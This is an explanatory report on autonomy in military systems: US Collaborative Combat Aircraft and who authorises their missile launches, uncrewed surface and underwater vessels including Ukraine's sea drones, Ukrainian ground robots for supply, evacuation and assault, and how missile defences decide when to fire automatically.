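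The Air Force buys the aircraft and its mission software separately. Flight software, which is closely tied to the airframe, keeps the jet stable, manages the engine and carries out commands such as "turn to this heading". Mission software chooses the heading, for example to follow a fighter or approach a target. The Air Force describes mission software as "software sold separately", according to D'Urso (2026) in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*.

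The software and the aircraft have to exchange information in a standard form. The government owns the standard, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so no supplier can lock the others out. Military Times reports that the Air Force had integrated autonomy software into both prototypes through this architecture by February 2026 and called that proof that software could move between suppliers and aircraft. The integration is good evidence that the connection works, but a program trained on one jet would presumably still need fresh testing on the other, because the two respond differently to the same command.

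In June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts, four months early and before either aircraft had fired a missile. It did not disclose the contracts' value. Six companies can compete for the mission software, and Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI began the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful in combat roles. Anduril is the only company with contracts for both an aircraft and its mission software.

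The Air Force has spoken of buying more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, but Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, gives a newer goal of at least 500 by 2032. For 2027, the Air Force has asked Congress for $996.5 million to start buying them, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*.

A General Atomics prototype crashed during testing earlier in 2026, and flights of the model stopped for a time before resuming, according to 45eNord.ca, a Canadian military news site. The site does not give a cause, and without one the crash is weak evidence about the software.

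### Who authorises the missile?

An FQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, and an FQ-42A did the same in November. Before the July firing, testers flew the aircraft with inert missiles to check its handling. They then checked in simulation that the aircraft passed the operator's commands to the weapon correctly. In outline, an attack runs as follows:

| Step | Who or what does it | In the 2026 firings |
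|---|---|---|
| Set limits for the attack | Pilot or other operator | Software worked within these limits |
| Find and track the target | Sensors and software | Testers supplied a digital target |
| Fly into a firing position | Mission and flight software | A real aircraft flew |
| Authorise release | Human operator | The Air Force reserves this decision for a person |
| Launch the missile | Software on the aircraft | From under the wing in July, from an internal bay in November |
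| Home in on the target | The missile | There was no physical target to hit |

The firings tested the launch and the link between operator, aircraft and weapon. Because the targets were digital, the firings did not test what happens when a target hides, jams a radar or turns out to be an airliner.

The official statement on the July test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two claims are consistent if the operator approves a particular aircraft as the target and software handles the launch, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if the operator set only an area and a type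 of aircraft, but the rule that a person decides on any release seems to exclude that, at least for now.

The rule also makes a CCA more dependent on its radio link than a small attack drone, which can finish its attack after losing contact because its pilot has already marked the target. Taken literally, the rule requires a CCA that is jammed before it receives authorisation to hold its fire. An enemy could then stop it from firing without shooting it down, which gives the Air Force a military reason to loosen the rule later. TWZ expects people to stay at least "on the loop" for the foreseeable future, especially to authorise lethal attacks, but also expects control arrangements to change as operators come to trust the software.

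### Comparable aircraft elsewhere

Turkey and Australia fired missiles from similar aircraft before the FQ-42A did, according to Rogoway. Turkey's Kızılelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. This was in one respect a harder test than the American firings, because the missile had a target to hit, but it does not show how much of the attack the software handled without an operator. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired the same type of missile as the American jets.

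China displayed several jet-powered uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Observers can learn from a parade that a country has built an airframe, but they can learn little about how well the software flies or who authorises an attack. The American programme is therefore much easier to judge than the Chinese one on mission software and human control.

### Pilot, wingman or risk?

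DARPA never presented its dogfighting programme as a way to replace pilots. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek describes a pilot who leaves the dogfight to software and supervises several aircraft as a "battle manager". The Gripen trials divided the work similarly, with Centaur flying and the pilot firing.

The CCA comes closer to replacing a wingman, the pilot who flies beside the leader of a formation. A wingman brings more missiles, another set of sensors and a second person's judgement about whether to shoot. The FQ-42A and FQ-44A supply the missiles and can carry sensors ahead of the crewed fighters, where the danger is greatest. Someone else has to decide whether they shoot, and F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air. If two F-22s flew with two FQ-44As instead of two more F-22s,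 half as many pilots would be in danger, but those two would have to decide whether each of the four aircraft should shoot while flying their own.

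## What do uncrewed boats and submarines do at sea?

Uncrewed vessels ram warships, shoot at aircraft, survey the seabed and hunt for mines. Steering one is in some ways easier than flying a fighter, because the open sea has few obstacles and another ship is usually minutes away. But a voyage can last for weeks with nobody aboard to clear a blocked fuel filter. The traffic rules also assume a human lookout, and radio hardly works under water.

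### A voyage on the surface

In 2026 the US Navy tested medium-sized uncrewed vessels from seven companies. Each had to sail for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles after a single command from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. Such a command typically gives a destination and some limits, and the software plans a route from charts of shallow water and shipping lanes.

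The vessel has to detect other ships. Radar measures their distance and direction, cameras help distinguish a tanker from a fishing boat, and most large ships broadcast their position and course by radio. The software needs all three because a warship may switch off its broadcast and a wooden boat may barely show on radar.

For each ship, the software predicts how close the two will pass if neither turns. If *r* is the other ship's position relative to the boat and *v* its relative velocity (both have a direction as well as a size), they are closest after a time

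*t* = −(*r* · *v*) ÷ |*v*|²

and the distance between them is then |*r* + *v* × *t*|. Suppose the boat is heading north at 12 knots, and a freighter 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north is heading west at the same speed. They will pass 0.7 nautical miles apart in about 17 minutes, with the boat crossing in front.

The 1972 international collision regulations require a powered vessel to keep clear of another crossing from its right and to avoid passing ahead of it. If the uncrewed boat turns 60 degrees to the right, it will pass behind the freighter and stay nearly 2 nautical miles away.

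The regulations also require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", action "in ample time" and respect for the "ordinary practice of seamen". Programmers have to turn these phrases into distances and times, and allow for the freighter's crew, who should hold their course but may turn if they doubt that the boat has seen them. The Navy assessed navigation under these regulations in its trials, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* (2026).

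A 26-hour trial is weaker evidence about breakdowns. If serious faults occur at random, once every *T* hours on average, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*T*). A vessel averaging one such fault every 500 hours would complete a 26-hour trial without one 95 percent of the time, but a 30-day patrol only 24 percent. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports a longer test, in which a T38 Devil Ray boat ran for 192 hours off California without a crew or escort, holding its position for part of that time.

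While its satellite link works, an armed boat can send pictures of a possible target to an operator, who decides whether to attack. If the link fails, the boat must hold its fire or act on earlier orders. Losing the link matters less when the target is fixed. Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026) reports that three American Corsair boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran on 12 July 2026, the first American use of sea drones in combat. A Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). In either mode, the boats were semi-autonomous weapons if people chose the facility beforehand.

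### Ukraine's boats in the Black Sea

Ukraine has used uncrewed boats far more than any other country, and people have steered most of them. The table lists some results Ukraine has claimed. Those up to 2025 come from the commander of Group 13, a military intelligence unit, in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). The two from 2026 come from Zoria's *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (2026) and Shephard Media's *November drone digest* (2026).

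| Date | Russian target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Missile boat Ivanovets | Sunk |
| February 2024 | Landing ship Tsezar Kunikov | Destroyed |
| March 2024 | Corvette Sergei Kotov | Sunk by five boats |
| December 2024 | Mi-8 helicopters | Two shot down, one damaged |
| May 2025 | Su-30 fighters | Two shot down |
| July 2026 | Patrol ship Izumrud | Sunk |
| November 2026 | Corvette Merkuriy, in Benghazi, Libya | Sunk after two of seven boats hit |

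Group 13's Magura boats come in several versions. The V5 rams its target and costs about $250,000 on the open market. The V7 carries Sidewinder missiles, which home in on an aircraft's heat after launch. Operators steer both from suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, screens and safety switches, according to The Independent's *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat* (2025).

Remote control lets the unit change its plans during an attack. Group 13 was pursuing a different target on the night it destroyed the Tsezar Kunikov, but new intelligence showed the landing ship heading towards the unit's boats, so the operators redirected them. If floating barriers block a harbour, the operator can detonate the first boat to clear a path for the rest.

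In December 2025 the commander described the search for targets as "part operator, part AI". He expects future boats to search by themselves and distinguish civilian ships from warships. A mistake could kill merchant sailors, because warships may sail among civilian vessels, as the Sergei Kotov did when it tried to escape. Even if the boats could always tell the two apart, that would not settle which ships to attack, because Ukraine also attacks some merchant ships deliberately. In November 2025 its Sea Baby boats hit two tankers that carried Russian oil. A Ukrainian source said both were out of use, but Turkish authorities reported only minor damage to one, according to Antena 3's *Ucraina a lovit petrolierele din flota-fantomă a Rusiei* (2025).

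Ships' radars usually detect a Magura only when it is a few kilometres away. At 35 knots, the top speed of the similar Corsair, a boat covers 3 kilometres in less than three minutes. Russia therefore searches from the air, but its pilots now keep their distance for fear of the missiles. Russia also uses small attack drones, which Group 13's commander called effective but not a critical threat.

The Russian fleet has largely abandoned its old base at Sevastopol for Novorossiysk, further from Ukraine, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Russian Patrol Boats and Maritime Patrol Aircraft* (2026). By December 2025 its ships rarely went more than 40 kilometres from port, and the commander of the campaign against them said it had "reached a plateau" for lack of targets at sea.

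Ukraine has since found other targets. In July 2026 Maguras carried small attack drones towards Crimea, where the drones struck two pieces of radar equipment, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Magura drone carriers struck Russian radar assets in occupied Crimea* (2026). Another uncrewed boat landed a ground robot on the Kinburn Spit. Ukraine also claims to have hit 105 ships in a campaign in the Sea of Azov, according to Timpul's *Prima bătălie navală între drone* (2026). The same article describes what Ukraine's navy calls the first battle between uncrewed boats, in which a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 used a remotely controlled machine gun to destroy a Russian boat that military intelligence had located. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the account. The navy claimed a second such victory in November.

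The sunken ships and the retreat from Sevastopol are strong evidence that the boats work. It is much less clear how often they work, because Group 13's account lists successes but not the boats it lost on the way. A ramming boat is lost even when it succeeds, and in Benghazi five of the seven boats did not hit the corvette.

### A mission under water

Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle cannot receive satellite navigation or send video. It can communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second but carries little data. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte sonar image would take more than two hours to send, so an operator cannot steer the vehicle with a joystick over such a link.

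*Integer Technologies, Bedrock Ocean and Liquid Robotics Complete Successful Maritime Autonomy Demonstration* (GlobeNewswire, July 2026) describes a survey mission that the three companies carried out for the US Navy in Monterey, California. The vehicles mapped the seabed and some stand-in infrastructure, then detected a new object or other change on a later survey. Software reduced each vehicle's position, battery level and condition to a short message, which the vehicle sent by sound to a floating relay. The relay passed it by satellite to operators ashore. Short messages save energy and make a vehicle harder to locate. The account comes from the manufacturers and gives no rate of missed changes or false alarms.

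Navigation is harder on longer missions. The Pentagon wants one group of vehicles to travel more than 1,000 nautical miles without satellite navigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026). Errors in a vehicle's estimated position add up on the way. The vehicle can correct them by matching sonar readings to a seabed map, or by surfacing for a satellite fix, which may reveal its position. If it meets a ship, it can turn or dive without human approval.

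An attack needs more instructions in advance. Australia's Ghost Shark, a large underwater vehicle built by Anduril, will be able to lay up to 12 sea mines or launch flying attack drones, according to Defense Daily's *Australia Unveils New Anduril Ghost Shark UUV Payloads*. People can choose the site of a minefield before the vehicle leaves port. The vehicle then only delivers the mines, which later react to whichever ship sets them off. A drone attack on a moving ship is harder to plan. The vehicle would have to raise an antenna to get approval, risking detection, or select the ship itself.

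### Mine clearance

Navies have used uncrewed underwater vehicles against mines for longer than against ships. American forces used them to hunt mines at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003. A vehicle, or a sonar towed by an uncrewed boat, scans the seabed in strips. Software flags shapes that could be mines, and an analyst usually reviews them. Another vehicle or a diver then takes a closer look, and the team destroys any confirmed mines.

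Scanning for mines is slow. A vehicle that moves at 3 knots and scans a strip 100 metres wide needs about 180 hours to cover a channel 50 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide. Ten vehicles would need 18 hours, and no sailor would have to enter the minefield for the search. But a low threshold for alerts can cancel much of this gain, because each rock or oil drum the software flags needs a second look.

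The US Navy's current mine-clearing equipment combines an uncrewed boat, a towed sonar and a crewed helicopter. According to ExecutiveGov, it reached initial readiness in 2023 and had its first two operational deployments in 2025. In April 2026 the American command for the Middle East announced that underwater drones would help clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The announcement shows that commanders trust the drones enough to send them, but not how many mines the drones found or missed.

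### American, Australian and Chinese programmes

Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the US Navy has researched uncrewed vessels for decades but turned few of them into regular programmes. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and blamed frequent changes of leadership and competition with traditional ships for money. The Navy had also fixed the requirements for its largest uncrewed vessels at the start, which made them slow to build and hard to adapt.

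The Navy has repeatedly changed its plans for medium surface vessels. In 2025 it decided to merge its medium and large programmes. That July it launched a successor programme, which it cancelled eight months later because the design was too narrow for the range of missions the Navy now had in mind, according to Military Times' *US Navy launches new Golden Fleet-era USV program, terminates old one* (2026). The tests described above are part of the replacement programme. In September 2026 the Navy ordered 30 vessels from three companies at an average of $40 million each, with the first due by the end of September 2027.

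Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) reports that in August the Navy fired the head of its robotics programme after eight months in the post, and that two excluded companies sued. The next round of tests drops the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea, to attract more suppliers. Small boats have entered service faster, and the Corsair went from production contract to combat in about seven months. Small boats have also had accidents, including one in a 2025 test off California, when a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck.

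The main American underwater vehicle is Boeing's Orca, an 85-foot diesel-electric craft. The Navy accepted the first test vehicle in December 2023. The Orca's delays led auditors to doubt in June 2025 that it would ever become a regular programme, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*. ExecutiveGov reported that the Navy reversed course in May 2026 and planned to fund two Orcas in fiscal 2027 and 16 by 2031.

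Deliveries of Ghost Shark have gone more smoothly, though that does not yet show how it performs on a long patrol. Australia signed a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion in September 2025, after Anduril had delivered three prototypes early and within budget, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). The first production vehicle arrived in January 2026, as planned, according to Sözcü's *Mürettebatsız yeni silah 'hayalet köpekbalığı' sahaya iniyor*. The minister for defence industry said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025) that the order is for "dozens" and that crews can launch the vehicle from a wharf.

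China exhibited a 58-metre armed uncrewed ship in 2024 and paraded two types of very large underwater vehicle in Beijing in September 2025. As with the combat aircraft in the same parade, outsiders can learn little from such displays about the software or who authorises an attack.

### Which of the crew's jobs remain?

Uncrewed vessels don't need cooking, cleaning or medical care on board. Software steers and does most of the lookout's work. With nobody on board to fight fires or make emergency repairs, the owner has to build in spare equipment or accept more losses.

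People ashore or on another ship do much of the remaining work. Engineers service the vessel between voyages, planners set its route and limits, and operators watch its messages and decide on attacks. Australia has created a unit for its uncrewed vessels, with a control centre and teams that deploy them, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In October 2026 an American uncrewed vessel sailed with a carrier strike group for the first time. Shephard Media's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* links to an article about what happens to uncrewed vessels if the ship that controls them sinks. Another ship would need the right equipment, codes and trained operators to take over.

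### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a marked ship of a state's armed forces, commanded by a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". On the traditional view, only warships may carry out attacks at sea or stop and search merchant ships in wartime.

Some lawyers read "manned" as requiring people on board, which is what the drafters had in mind. Others reply that the definition is meant to make a disciplined force answerable for the ship, and that operators ashore can satisfy it. The second reading suits a Magura, which an operator steers by joystick. It fits less well for a submarine that has been out of contact for a week. A third view is that a boat built to ram its target is a weapon, like a torpedo, and needs no legal status of its own. That would not cover a vessel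 that fires missiles and returns.

Immunity from seizure is a partly separate question, because the convention also protects government ships on non-commercial service. In 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea. The US government called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back, and China returned it five days later. The incident did not settle the legal question, but it showed that a navy can seize an uncrewed vessel without taking anyone prisoner.

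The duty to rescue people is harder to transfer to people ashore. After a battle at sea, the law of war requires each side to take all possible measures to collect the shipwrecked and wounded. In June 2026 a Corsair, an uncrewed boat, picked up two American aviators whose helicopter had crashed off Oman and carried them to where another helicopter could hoist them up. But an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to pull an unconscious sailor out of the water.

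## How much of the infantry's work can ground robots do?

In the Ukrainian brigades that use ground robots most, the robots now carry most supplies to the front line and bring back some of the wounded, but they rarely fight. Compared with any vehicle, a soldier on foot still deals better with broken ground and with people who may be enemies, prisoners or civilians.

### Why land is hardest for a machine

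A ground robot has to cross whatever lies in its way, whereas a boat on the open sea can steer around the few objects it meets. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, which are cheap and easy to repair. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop such vehicles. An officer interviewed for LB.ua's *If there’s a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026) said that some models cannot cross swamps or steep slopes. A heavier load also shortens a robot's range because it drains the battery faster.

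Ruins, trees and folds in the ground block radio signals. A Russian military research institute reported that operators of Russia's Uran-9, an armed tracked robot, lost control of it 19 times in Syria in 2018, twice for up to an hour and a half. Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that a fibre-optic cable avoids jamming but snags on trees and stones and breaks. The American company SpaceX may limit the use of satellite links. Ukrainian crews therefore fit several links to each robot.

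Lost links seem to destroy few ground robots, perhaps because a robot that loses contact merely stops. A soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade told David Kirichenko, for a Forbes analysis, that 75 to 80 percent of the robots are eventually lost to small attack drones, and very few to jamming.

People are harder for ground robots to deal with than terrain. Soldiers hide in houses, surrender, or lie wounded beside others who are still fighting, and civilians may live nearby. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) describes a Ukrainian drone pilot studying marks beside a well near the front. They looked like animal tracks, but someone could have stopped there for water, so the pilot decided to check again later. An armed robot that had to decide at once would have to rely on the same poor evidence.

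### A supply run

A supply run starts with an order for water, food or ammunition. An officer in the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot battalion told Koval (2026), in *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*, that the battalion's software processes and schedules orders much as the delivery app Glovo does. Trucks and then smaller vehicles bring the cargo as far forward as they can at tolerable risk. Bidochko (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that soldiers used to carry it the rest of the way on foot.

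Indyukhova watched one run near Kupiansk. At midnight, soldiers hurriedly loaded drones, food and fuel onto several vehicles while Russian attack drones circled 5 kilometres away. A pilot 40 kilometres away drove the first robot, nicknamed Dream, and a crew at another post flew a reconnaissance drone above it, because a robot's low camera shows little of the surroundings. The trip should have taken two hours, but halfway there the pilot stopped because a Russian drone had appeared. About an hour later, Dream came under attack and its cargo caught fire. The other deliveries arrived, and the unit's commander thought mechanics could probably repair Dream.

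When a robot does arrive, soldiers at the position unload it and the pilot drives it back. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that one unit used a single Termit robot for 18 trips in a month. The robot was moving for 88.5 hours, or almost five hours per trip, and somebody usually has to drive it during that time.

Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* describes a test by Ukraine's Lava regiment of software that takes over most of the driving. One vehicle first drove the route and scanned it with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then followed this model, using cameras to recognise the road, its edges and any obstacles. The software drove 93 percent of the 20-kilometre route, and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* overstates the result by saying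 that the robot made the journey without human intervention.

The regiment wants one dispatcher to supervise several robots, which could also keep going if the satellite link failed. But a vehicle has to survey the route first, and new craters or mines can make the survey outdated. Mykola Zinkevych, whose company ran the machine-gun robot at the crossroads, does not want armed robots to drive themselves. In dev.ua's *50% of our unit’s fighters are former SZChshnyky*, he says the robot should only replace a soldier's hands, though he accepts AI that helps to aim or watch a sector.

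### A casualty evacuation

Before evacuating a wounded soldier, commanders decide whether a robot has a better chance of succeeding than a crewed vehicle or stretcher-bearers. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, they judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot called Bizon. The round trip of about 24 kilometres took 12 hours. An attack drone hit the robot and the operator briefly lost contact with it, but the wounded soldier survived, Bidochko reports.

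Infantry may have to help where the robot picks up a soldier. The officer quoted by LB.ua described a soldier whom his unit could not reach for a couple of days because Russian drones covered 100 metres of open ground. The unit sacrificed one robot as a decoy and drove another as close as possible. Infantry shot down drones attacking the second robot, and the team loaded the soldier onto it and covered him with a ballistic blanket. The operator then steered the robot through mined checkpoints to a safe zone 3 kilometres away.

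The operator drove the robot, but the infantry still had to lift the wounded. A robot of this kind cannot lift an unconscious patient or stop bleeding on the way, and a platoon commander quoted by UNIAN admits that the wounded do not always agree to travel on one. Evacuations can also use up many robots. Six failed to reach a soldier who was trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back.

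It is unclear how common such evacuations are. The 3rd Assault Brigade told Ukrainian media that robots carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts the robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 percent. The second figure may include ambulance journeys far behind the front, so the two do not necessarily conflict. But this brigade is one of the best equipped with robots, so its practice is a poor guide to the rest of the army.

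### What the mission counts include

Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) reports 28,491 for September, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 for October. The total from January to October is about 171,000.

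A mission in these figures is a verified supply or evacuation trip that a unit has recorded in DELTA, the military's battlefield data system. In spring, the ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* described the same series as "combat and logistical" missions. *Killer robots*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, said that armed robots had carried out all 9,000. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the ministry's later list gives 9,072 supply and evacuation missions for March.

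Units earn points for their missions and spend them on equipment. Evacuating one wounded soldier earns 70 to 120 points, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). This gives units a reason to report missions they might once have left unrecorded, and the points system was only weeks old in January. From January to May, the number of units using robots rose from 117 to 230, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s robot army has already completed 50,000 battlefield missions this year* (2026). Missions per unit fell slightly, from about 64 a month to 61, so the growth in missions up to May came from more units taking part, or at least reporting.

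The Kyiv Independent says that the system logs successful missions, so the totals do not show how many robots failed to arrive. They are also a poor measure of how much cargo the robots carried. The 3rd Assault Brigade has better figures on cargo. Its monthly robotic deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. If a soldier carries 20 kilograms, 300 tons is about 15,000 loads.

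About 95 percent of this brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. Most of the rest are presumably engineering tasks, such as laying and clearing mines.

### Robots in combat

The Droid that guarded a crossroads for 45 days drove to its position each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* reports that the robot's gun carries 300 rounds. Such a gun can fire that many in under a minute of continuous shooting. The robot could keep small groups from crossing, but a sustained assault would probably have exhausted its ammunition long before it was next reloaded.

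In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only uncrewed systems. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* found it unclear which mission he meant, but the New York Times links the claim to an attack in the Kharkiv region that Zinkevych's soldiers had filmed in summer 2025. Several remotely controlled robots, each with 30 kilograms of explosives, drove towards a trench. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, and one robot blew itself up. As another approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. Aerial drones escorted two of them to the Ukrainian lines, according to the brigade's statement in Defense One (2026).

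The attackers drove the defenders out of the trench and took prisoners without sending infantry into the assault. After such attacks, however, soldiers must still deploy to hold the ground, or at least to change the robots' batteries, according to The New York Times.

Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade announced in July 2026 that an uncrewed boat had landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The robot carried a machine gun with AI-assisted targeting, and the brigade's video shows it firing at a Russian installation. Trench Art's *Ukraine Just Organized The First All-Robot D-Day* (2026) dates the landing to 25 June and says it was probably "more an experiment than a serious military operation". Bidochko compares it with a 2024 raid on the spit in which commandos landed, destroyed equipment and withdrew. The robot replaced the landing party for one attack, but Ukraine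 did not gain a foothold on the spit.

A much larger attack apparently failed in late October near Lyman. Russian channels reported that 28 ground robots had advanced: 18 with pairs of single-shot grenade launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. They said Russian reconnaissance detected the robots and drones stopped the attack. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) says that by 6 November Ukraine's command had confirmed neither the number nor the outcome. Axe is more confident that the attack happened, but says the Russian video does not show whether any robot got close enough to fire.

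The same army corps reported better results from Operation Vivaldi, an offensive that ended two weeks earlier. Its robots shelled Russian positions and then exploded inside the fortifications, while Ukrainian jammers hindered Russian drones. Centrum.cz's *Útočná skupina bez jediného člověka* (2026) reports the corps's claim that the Russians believed an entire assault group was attacking. The corps did not publish casualties for this attack. The contrast suggests that robots need protection from drones during the approach as much as infantry do. However, two episodes, each described by the winning side, are weak evidence.

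### Armed sentries and other armies

A gun that guards one place avoids many of these problems. It does not have to drive, a cable can supply power and commands, and its cameras watch the same ground every day. Around 2010 South Korea began testing Samsung's SGR-A1, a machine-gun turret, in the Demilitarized Zone along the border with North Korea. It can detect a person by day or night and demand a password. Accounts differ on whether it can fire by itself, and the manufacturer said in 2010 that it could not. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, designed its Super aEgis II turret to fire without an operator, then added a password lock because customers wanted a person to authorise each shot.

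Few people are allowed into the Korean demilitarized zone, so software can treat anyone there as suspicious. But it cannot tell an infiltrator from a defector, and North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone to defect. Fixed guns are also easy to locate. Israel had installed remotely controlled guns along the Gaza fence, and on 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to disable guns and communications towers before its fighters broke through.

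Most other armies are far behind Ukraine in ground robots. In C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026), a Latvian battalion commander says that ground robots let one side surprise an opponent that had only aerial drones at a NATO exercise in Latvia in May 2026. Britain promised money for ground robots in June, according to Rozouvan's *UK plans to invest in UGVs in context of Ukraine experience* (2026). The same month, Germany and Ukraine agreed to jointly produce several thousand Termit-type robots. Russia, like Ukraine, is experimenting with robots that carry explosives into fortified positions.

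### Which tasks have moved?

Machines have taken over carrying supplies more fully than any other infantry task, though the change is uneven and mostly limited to Ukrainian forces. A few well-equipped units have shifted evacuation to robots. Robots also lay and clear mines, but the mission counts exclude this work. They have attacked trenches and guarded positions only in isolated cases, with operators in control.

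Drones have taken prisoners when the prisoners cooperated. The two Russians captured in the Kharkiv region could walk and followed directions given by drone. If one had been too badly wounded to move, or had hidden a grenade, soldiers would have had to go forward to carry or search him.

Holding ground is different from shooting at whoever crosses it. Kirichenko (2026) argues in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that when small Russian groups slip into towns, soldiers have to clear the buildings and stay in them. Zinkevych expects technology to take over many of an infantryman's tasks but says an army controls territory only where it has infantry. In Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian brigade sent a robot with 300 kilograms of explosives into an apartment building that eight Russian soldiers had entered. The explosion damaged the building, and another robot then brought equipment to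 the Ukrainian soldiers who had surrounded it.

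## When do defences against missiles and drones fire by themselves?

Defences fire by themselves mainly when a missile would arrive before a person could approve each shot. The crew of a warship under missile attack may have only half a minute to respond. Drones are slower and usually leave more time, so a person can more often decide whether to fire.

### How much time does a crew have?

Radar waves travel almost in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect it is roughly

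*d* = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres high can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the sea at about 28 kilometres. The missile then needs about 92 seconds to reach the ship at 300 metres per second, or 31 seconds at 900. A radar on a helicopter at 1,000 metres could detect the faster missile 139 kilometres away and give the crew 155 seconds. Navies can therefore gain time with better-placed sensors as well as with automation.

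### From detection to firing

Software can perform every step of an engagement listed in *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship manuals: detecting, tracking and identifying targets, evaluating threats, pairing them with weapons, engaging them and assessing the result.

The defence system first links repeated radar echoes into a track with a position, height and speed. To classify the track, it compares these values with stored profiles. It also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because the equipment may have failed.

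Software then ranks the threats, largely by time to arrival. A missile 20 kilometres away travelling at 900 metres per second arrives in 22 seconds, before one 10 kilometres away travelling at 300 metres per second, which takes 33. Next, the software assigns a weapon that can reach each threat in time. After firing, it checks whether the track has disappeared and whether another shot is needed.

A pause for human approval can leave a ship too little time for a second shot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ship's interceptors fly as fast as the incoming missile, 900 metres per second, and each has a 70 percent chance of hitting. If the ship fires 10 seconds after detection, the first interceptor meets the missile about 9 kilometres out. The crew can take 3 seconds to check the result and still fire a second interceptor, which raises the overall chance of a hit to 91 percent. If a person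 takes another 10 seconds to approve the first launch, the second interceptor would meet the missile only about 1 kilometre from the ship, probably too close to work. The ship could launch two interceptors together, but it would then use two for every missile instead of an average of 1.3.

### Three levels of control

| What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
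| Approves each attack | The weapon does not fire | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Supervises | The weapon fires | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Switches the system on | The weapon fires, often before anyone can react | Phalanx ship gun in automatic mode |

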